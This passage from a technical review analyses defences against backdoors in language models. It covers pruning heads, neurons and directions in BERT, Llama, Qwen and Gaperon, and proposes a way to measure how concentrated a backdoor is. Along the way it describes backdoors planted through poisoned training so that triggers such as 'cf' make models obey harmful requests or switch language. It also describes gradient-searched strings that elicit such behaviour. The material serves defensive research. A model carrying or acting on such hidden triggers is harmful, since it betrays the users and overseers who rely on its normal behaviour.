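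Chapagain and colleagues conclude that gradient-based pruning is best for syntactic triggers, while reinforcement learning and Bayesian pruning are better for stylistic ones. Accuracy was between 91.0 and 92.8 per cent for all six pruning methods, so the choice depends mostly on attack success rate.

The syntactic result is reasonably well supported. Gradient pruning beats layer variance, random ensembles and Bayesian pruning by several points, more than the spread between runs. The stylistic result is weaker, because the best three of the six methods are only about 2 points apart. Reinforcement learning also did no better than fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, which removes no heads.

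Random pruning, a useful control, did as well against HiddenKiller as layer variance and Bayesian pruning, so those two methods don't seem to have found the heads that mattered to the backdoor. The control isn't perfect, since combining several models can itself change the results.

The reinforcement-learning method is also more like PURE than its name suggests. Apart from occasional random choices, it removes the head with the lowest variance. Its ASRs of 35.54 and 28.11 per cent are close to the 35.56 and 27.43 per cent that Zhao, Xu and Yuan got from PURE's pruning step alone.

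Chapagain and colleagues appear to have copied the averages for fine-tuning, the higher learning rate and PURE from the PURE paper, since the numbers match exactly. Zhao, Xu and Yuan tested on 872 sentences and used 6,730 for validation, while Chapagain and colleagues describe the reverse. If they did copy the averages, the old and new methods were scored on different sentences, and differences of a point or two between them mean little.

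Chapagain and colleagues didn't test rare-word triggers such as "cf", for which head pruning has a clearer rationale. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that a syntactic or stylistic trigger spreads attention over many tokens, so no single token draws an unusual amount. The six methods might rank differently against rare-word triggers.

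### Heads and neurons under the same attacks

Jin and colleagues also compared PURE with neuron fine-pruning on BERT, again using task-specific attacks, five for each of two tasks. ASR was lower after PURE in eight of the ten cases, and averaged 25.6 per cent against 29.8 for fine-pruning. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 88.2 and 88.7 per cent.

The difference can't be attributed to removing heads instead of neurons, because PURE also includes the attention penalty, which accounted for most of PURE's effect against two of the three rare-word attacks in its ablation. The stopping rules also differed: Jin and colleagues stopped fine-pruning after accuracy had dropped by more than 4 per cent, but let PURE continue until accuracy reached 85 per cent.

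Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) come closer to a matched test in *ToxScreen*, but they use generative models and backdoors that target particular behaviours. They removed either attention heads or whole feed-forward layers at the same nominal rates. For backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, removing half of the heads cut the average ASR from about 21 to 10 per cent, while removing half of the feed-forward layers cut it to about 7 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter in both cases. These results give no reason to think that heads are the better target in general, although removing an entire feed-forward layer is much cruder than removing its dormant neurons.

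For task-agnostic backdoors in text encoders, none of these studies compared pruning heads with pruning feed-forward neurons under matched conditions. The NeuBA experiments pruned output units from both kinds of sublayer together, so their success can't be attributed to either one.

A matched test would also need to define equal amounts of pruning for heads and neurons. In BERT-base, one head has 196,800 parameters, about as many as 128 intermediate neurons. Removing a third of the heads would disable 9.4 million parameters, half as many as removing a third of the neurons. An experimenter could match the number of parameters, or the loss of clean accuracy after the same retraining, and measure the ASR for both. Also pruning random heads and neurons, as controls, would show whether either selection rule finds the backdoor or merely damages the encoder.

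## How concentrated the backdoor is

Pruning should work well against a backdoor that depends on a small group of components, and badly against one spread through the whole encoder. We can't tell from the pruning experiments on NeuBA and POR which kind of backdoor these attacks create, because the researchers chose which components to prune by their activity on clean text. When an attack survives, the backdoor may be widespread, or this method may have missed the components it depends on.

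Concentration here means the size of the smallest set of components whose removal stops the attack while clean behaviour survives:

k = min |S|, where ASR(S) ≤ ASR₀ + ε and Acc(S) ≥ Acc₀ − δ

ASR(S) and Acc(S) are the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy after removing the set S. ASR₀ is the ASR of a clean model, Acc₀ is the accuracy before the removal, and ε and δ are small tolerances that the experimenter chooses. A small k means a concentrated backdoor. k depends on the kind of component, the tasks used to check clean behaviour and whether the model is trained further after the removal. Some backdoors may have no set that meets both conditions.

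Each successful removal of the backdoor puts an upper limit on k, but a failed attempt provides very little evidence about k. There are about 10¹⁶⁴ ways to pick 50 of BERT-base's 36,864 intermediate neurons, too many to test, so a better search might always find a smaller set.

### Fifty neurons among thousands

Zhu and colleagues counted between 1,209 and 2,065 trigger-only neurons, but these counts don't measure k, because a neuron can respond to the trigger without contributing to the attack. The number of neurons a defender deletes before the attack stops doesn't measure k either, because it also depends on the quality of the ranking.

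Suppose 50 intermediate neurons carry a backdoor, and each moves the classifier's margin by 0.2 towards the attacker's label. Together they shift it by 10, which is enough to change the label of a text with a margin of 4. The defender deletes neurons in order of dormancy. By chance, 20 of the 50 are in the lowest third of the ranking, 28 in the lowest half and 38 in the lowest two thirds.

| Neurons deleted | Backdoor neurons left | Remaining shift | Label of the text |
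|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10.0 | Attacker's |
| 12,288 by dormancy | 30 | 6.0 | Attacker's |
| 18,432 by dormancy | 22 | 4.4 | Attacker's |
| 24,576 by dormancy | 12 | 2.4 | Correct |
| 31 of the backdoor neurons | 19 | 3.8 | Correct |

The attack still works after half the encoder's intermediate neurons are removed, yet k is only 31 for this text, assuming that clean text doesn't need those 31 neurons. This is below 50 because the shift becomes too small to change the label before all 50 backdoor neurons are gone. In this example, choosing neurons by dormancy is hardly better than choosing them at random. Deleting a random two thirds of the neurons would remove about 33 of the 50 and leave a shift of 3.4, which would also restore the correct label.

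The real POR encoder behaved much like this on SST-2, where its best trigger still worked 63.6 per cent of the time after Zhu and colleagues removed half the neurons. But a backdoor that uses several thousand neurons could have produced the same result.

### Few detectors, many output coordinates

The value of k can also differ greatly between intermediate neurons and output units. POR's target vectors have +1 or −1 in all 768 coordinates. In principle, one intermediate neuron could produce such a vector, because neuron i adds aᵢvᵢ to the main stream and vᵢ has 768 entries. If the neuron's activation is 4 and the entries of vᵢ are ±0.25, it adds the whole pattern, and deleting the neuron removes it.

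A defender who prunes output units has to zero out the same pattern one coordinate at a time. Zeroing half of the coordinates leaves a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the original. If the classifier's weights are spread evenly, that vector still has half the original's effect on the label. The share of output units that Zhang and colleagues had to prune is therefore weak evidence of how many neurons detect the trigger.

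Adding a fixed vector doesn't erase what the sentence has already contributed, but it can outweigh it. Suppose the sentence's part of the [CLS] vector has length 10 and the trigger adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to it. After rescaling, the outputs for two unrelated sentences have a cosine similarity of:

100² ÷ (100² + 10²) = 0.99

Zhao and colleagues measured the same similarity between triggered texts in a backdoored BERT. Fifty neurons could produce this effect if each added a vector of length 2 in the same direction, but the NeuBA and POR losses don't favour using so few. Gradient descent adjusts every neuron that can reduce the error, so thousands may each contribute a little.

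### Resetting the top of BERT

Zhang and colleagues also tried resetting the last layer of the NeuBA encoder, the pooler, or both to random values. The pooler is a small layer between the [CLS] vector and the classifier, with a 768 × 768 weight matrix and about 0.5 per cent of BERT's parameters. Resetting only the pooler worked best. The table gives the ASR in per cent for each label.

| Task | Label | No defence | Pooler reset |
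|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive | 100.0 | 58.0 |
| SST-2 | Negative | 93.0 | 7.2 |
| OLID | Offensive | 99.9 | 26.6 |
| OLID | Not offensive | 91.9 | 75.9 |
| Enron | Spam | 99.2 | 26.7 |
| Enron | Not spam | 92.5 | 1.9 |

This intervention changed the clean scores by no more than half a point, and it helps a good deal with some labels and much less with others. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that BERT stores the backdoor mainly in its top layers seems too strong. Resetting the last layer as well as the pooler didn't improve the defence, and Zhu and colleagues found that NeuBA survived the deletion of every intermediate neuron in the last layer.

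Another possibility is that the triggers still shift the [CLS] vector as before, but the new pooler sends them all to the same label. The attacker could then still force a label but could not choose which one. Similarly, in the same paper's tests of VGG, an image network, with batch normalisation, all the triggers led to one label on two of the three tasks.

The average success rates allow a rough check of this explanation. If the best trigger could still force one label completely in every run, the two rates for a task would add up to at least 100. They add up to 102.5 on OLID, 65.2 on SST-2 and 28.6 on Enron. The explanation could work for OLID, but on Enron the reset must have weakened the attack itself. A newly trained pooler may become insensitive to the directions in which the triggers move the [CLS] vector, since its training data contains no triggers.

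None of this identifies a small set of neurons. The backdoor's location also varies between architectures. In VGG without batch normalisation, resetting the last layer left the ASR at 97.8 per cent or higher for all six labels.

### Searching for the smallest set with the trigger

Studies from 2026 search for a backdoor's components more directly, but in generative language models. The attacker makes the model refuse a request, obey a harmful one or change language. The model could already do all of these things, unlike producing an arbitrary target vector.

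Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring k in *SafeSeek*. They knew the trigger and gave each neuron a mask of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). They adjusted the masks by gradient descent on 100 examples so that the model would answer clean prompts as before, answer triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent, and lose as few neurons as possible. They count any output coordinate of an attention or feed-forward weight matrix as a neuron.

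The researchers planted three backdoors in each of two models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent before and after removal, on the dataset used to plant the backdoor and on a different one.

| Model | Trigger and effect | Neurons removed | ASR, same dataset | ASR, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Phrase, refuses requests | 0.42% | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.4 |
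| Llama 3.1 | "cf", obeys harmful requests | 0.13% | 90.6 → 5.5 | 96.1 → 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Poetic style, mislabels news | 0.14% | 100.0 → 15.2 | 100.0 → 30.1 |
| Qwen3 | Phrase, refuses requests | 0.18% | 98.8 → 1.2 | 99.6 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3 | "cf", obeys harmful requests | 0.13% | 85.6 → 6.3 | 89.5 → 6.3 |
| Qwen3 | Poetic style, mislabels news | 0.08% | 100.0 → 10.9 | 100.0 → 6.6 |

These shares are very small, but Llama has more than a million neurons by this definition, so 0.42 per cent is still several thousand. Removing them lowered Llama's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 68.8 to 67.2 per cent. The effect was larger on clean prompts from the dataset used to plant the backdoor, where the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 80.2 to 72.1 per cent.

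One control experiment shows why the definition of k has to include clean behaviour. When Yu and colleagues left out the step that keeps masks strictly on or off during training, the search removed only 0.10 per cent of neurons and the ASR fell to zero. But the attack failed because the model no longer worked. Its score on a set of maths problems also fell to zero, and its MMLU score fell to 25.9 per cent, about what guessing would give.

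The type of unit removed also mattered. When the search could remove only whole attention heads, it removed 3.61 per cent of them, and the refusal backdoor in Llama still worked 6.6 per cent of the time on the original dataset and 14.4 per cent of the time on the other dataset.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of neurons that could run the refusal backdoor without the rest of the model. This set made up 1.7 per cent of neurons in Llama and about 6.8 per cent in Qwen, more than they had to remove to disable the backdoor. That isn't surprising, since breaking one necessary step can stop a process with many steps.

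In Llama, the neurons in both the backdoor circuit and the cleaned model made up 1.70 per cent of neurons. If that is a share of all neurons, like the other figures, almost the entire circuit was still in the model after the removal, and the deleted neurons were mostly outside it. Yu and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities. It seems to me instead that the cleaned model kept nearly everything the backdoor needs to run on its own, and that other neurons now prevent it from running.

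A backdoor like NeuBA could be much less concentrated, because training that is longer and doesn't restrict the weight changes gives it far more opportunity to spread over the network. Yu and colleagues planted their backdoor with 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, using LoRA, which restricted the change to each weight matrix to 16 directions. Zhang and colleagues trained NeuBA for 40,000 steps of 160 texts each, or 6.4 million texts in total.

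### Searching without the trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who doesn't know the trigger. Its method, DeCNIP, first searches for three-token strings that make the model respond to harmful requests as it would to harmless ones. The search starts from "!!!" and uses gradients to pick better tokens. Most of the strings it found were gibberish with no connection to the real triggers, but they worked about as well. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, their average success rate was 80.3 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for the real triggers.

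The method then compares feed-forward activations with and without these strings and selects neurons whose average activation rises sharply or, in some matrices, changes sign. It multiplies these neurons' weights by a small factor rather than deleting them. The paper gives this factor as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. On average, this affected about 0.1 per cent of neurons. Across five models and four attacks, the average ASR of the original triggers fell from 65.2 to 2.5 per cent, and the models kept about 97 per cent of their performance on ordinary tasks. PURE, the attention-head method, left an average ASR of 31.8 per cent in the same comparison.

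Li and colleagues adjusted the selection thresholds for each model to keep the share of neurons within a reasonable range, so the figure of 0.1 per cent does not measure k. More importantly, performance on ordinary tasks collapsed when they reduced the factor almost to zero, so the selected neurons must also contribute to performance on clean prompts. Deleting them would stop the attack but fail the other half of the definition.

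The search adapts GCG, a technique for finding strings that make unpoisoned models obey harmful requests. Some of the selected neurons may therefore be part of how the model normally refuses such requests, not part of the backdoor. Running the same search on a clean copy of each model would help to distinguish the two. The search also kept only strings that reached 90 per cent of the original trigger's success rate, a rate that a real defender wouldn't know.

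A similar search on a text encoder would need a different goal, since encoders don't produce refusals. The trigger search in *Patronus*, which looks for words that make different texts produce nearly the same output, could supply the triggers.

### A trigger planted during pretraining

LoRA backdoors are added late in a model's training, so they may be unusually easy to remove. By contrast, Gaperon's developers planted its language-switching triggers during pretraining. Gaperon is the family of English–French language models that Antoun and colleagues used for their sparse autoencoder experiments. The French trigger is three Latin words, or nine tokens.

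Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced this trigger through the version with 8 billion parameters. They knew the trigger and pruned nothing. Instead, they ran the model once with the trigger intact and once with noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, then copied the activation of one component from the intact run into the damaged one. The recovery score measures how much of the switch to French returns:

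recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) ÷ (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

LD is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English tokens. "Clean" here means the run with the trigger intact.

In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads move information from the trigger's tokens to the last token. No head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the top ten together account for only 20 to 25 per cent. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, where no feed-forward sublayer seems to add to it. The feed-forward sublayer in the last layer turns the signal into French and accounts for about 63 per cent of the effect. The early part of this process resembles what happens in the POR encoder, which also seems to combine the pieces of a trigger before [CLS] attends to them.

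The backdoor thus looks widely spread when measured by attention heads but highly concentrated when measured by feed-forward sublayers. The 63 per cent measures how much of the switch one sublayer's output can restore, not how few of its neurons a defender could delete to remove the backdoor. The model also uses that sublayer to produce ordinary French.

Replacing the whole vector at the trigger's last token stopped the switch at every layer, which Kulumba and colleagues describe as a bottleneck. This result partly follows from the set-up. The trigger came at the end of the prompt, and a generative model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so any effect must eventually appear there. The result is more informative for the middle layers, because later attention heads could have copied the signal from another position and evidently didn't. Even so, this one position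 holds a vector of 4,096 numbers that also carries the meaning of the text, and corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the attention heads that matter most to the trigger with those that matter most when the preceding text is in French or German. The experiments covered Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The researchers knew the triggers, and ranked heads by swapping in activations from other inputs. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both cases, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The paper concludes that the triggers reuse the model's ordinary language components, and warns that simply removing those components could harm the model's general abilities.

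When the researchers removed the shared heads in a follow-up test, the model became noticeably worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. For French, the two larger models showed no significant effect. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which makes French something of a default. The French result also means that the highest-scoring heads were not essential to the French switch, so ranking components cannot replace removing them and measuring the effect.

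Antoun and colleagues had more success with features of the main stream. Besides the French result, they removed a group of features in layer 15 and cut the rate of German continuations from 92 per cent to zero. Both results came from autoencoders with a sparsity setting of L₀ = 1. If this means about one feature was active per token, removing it would leave little more than a constant vector at that position. Removing a small number of features could therefore be nearly as drastic as wiping the position.

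Their larger model also had features that detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible, while the smaller model had none. In an encoder with several triggers, shared components would let a defender who finds any one trigger disable them all.

### Neurons or directions

Neuron pruning assumes that the neuron is a sensible unit to remove. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of a network's computation but not a natural unit for human understanding, which was one reason to look for features with sparse autoencoders instead. The case against neurons has since weakened, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely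 as autoencoder features do. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons.

This makes it more plausible that a few neurons could carry a backdoor, but ordinary computations may not be a good guide to what an attacker's training produces. A backdoor can be simple when described as a direction but still be spread across many neurons. If a signal runs along a single direction shared equally by all 3,072 intermediate neurons of a BERT layer, deleting 50 of them reduces it by only 1.6 per cent. Removing the direction would eliminate the signal.

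*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* gives evidence for this kind of structure in models that answer questions about images. The defender doesn't know the trigger but has the weights from before fine-tuning, W_pre. Subtracting them from the backdoored weights W_bd gives the update ΔW. The method uses a singular value decomposition to break this update into directions, then compares the largest ones with those from a short run of clean fine-tuning.

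In one model, most directions were within 30 degrees of a clean counterpart. For each of six attacks, however, one was more than 70 degrees away. The paper calls such directions hijacked, and removes them with:

W_new = W_bd − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

The columns of D are the hijacked directions. This step changes the weights of every neuron that uses them, usually by a small amount, and deletes no neurons.

Removing the hijacked directions reduced the ASR to zero, but keeping only those directions and discarding the rest of the update produced a weak attack. As in *SafeSeek*, the backdoor needs the removed part but cannot run on that part alone. It seems to also depend on the changes that taught the model its legitimate task.

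A defence can also break the attack without removing these directions. Fine-pruning left at least 93 per cent of the update's strength along them, measured by its squared size, yet it reduced the ASR of BadNets, the simplest of the six attacks, from 99.4 to 0.6 per cent on an image-captioning task. On the same task, an attack that blends a picture into the whole image still had an ASR of 86.9 per cent after fine-pruning. This may be because some backdoors pass through a few idle neurons on the way to their direction and others don't, but that is speculation.

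Another practical drawback of using directions is that the defender can identify hijacked ones only by comparing them with a clean reference. A dormancy score needs no reference, though it has other drawbacks. When the defender compared three directions, several attacks still worked, but comparing ten stopped every attack tested.

### An experiment on NeuBA and POR

The methods from 2026 could measure k for the encoders released with NeuBA and POR. BERT-base is small by current standards, and because these attacks aim at a known vector, an experimenter can measure the backdoor before choosing a task. The experiment might go as follows.

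1. Insert the trigger into each sentence, and make a matching version with a harmless rare word that splits into the same number of tokens. All the other words then keep their positions.
2. Learn a mask over the 36,864 intermediate neurons that moves the triggered [CLS] vector back to that of the matching sentence and leaves the output for clean text unchanged.
3. Repeat this with limits of 10, 50, 250, 1,000 and 5,000 deleted neurons, and test each mask on new sentences.
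4. Keep the masked neurons at zero, fine-tune the encoder on several tasks, and measure maximum ASR and accuracy. At least one task should be harder than sorting reviews, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.
5. Delete the same numbers of neurons by dormancy and at random, with the same fine-tuning.

If pruning 50 neurons chosen with the trigger stopped the attack, while pruning 50 chosen by dormancy had no effect, the ranking would be at fault, and pruning could work with a better score. If pruning even 5,000 well-chosen neurons were not enough, pruning intermediate neurons would be the wrong approach, and methods that adjust weights throughout the encoder would have a clear advantage. Small masks might also stop the attack but noticeably lower accuracy on the harder task, as one would expect if the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary language processing.

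The experimenter should learn a separate mask for each trigger and one for all the triggers together. If the masks for NeuBA's six triggers hardly overlapped, the k that matters to a defender would be roughly six times the k for a single trigger.

The same procedure would work for output units, attention heads and directions. For directions, the update to analyse would be the backdoored encoder's weights minus the official BERT's. Because a direction can affect every neuron in a layer, the comparison should hold the loss of clean accuracy equal, as for heads and neurons, rather than the number of units removed.
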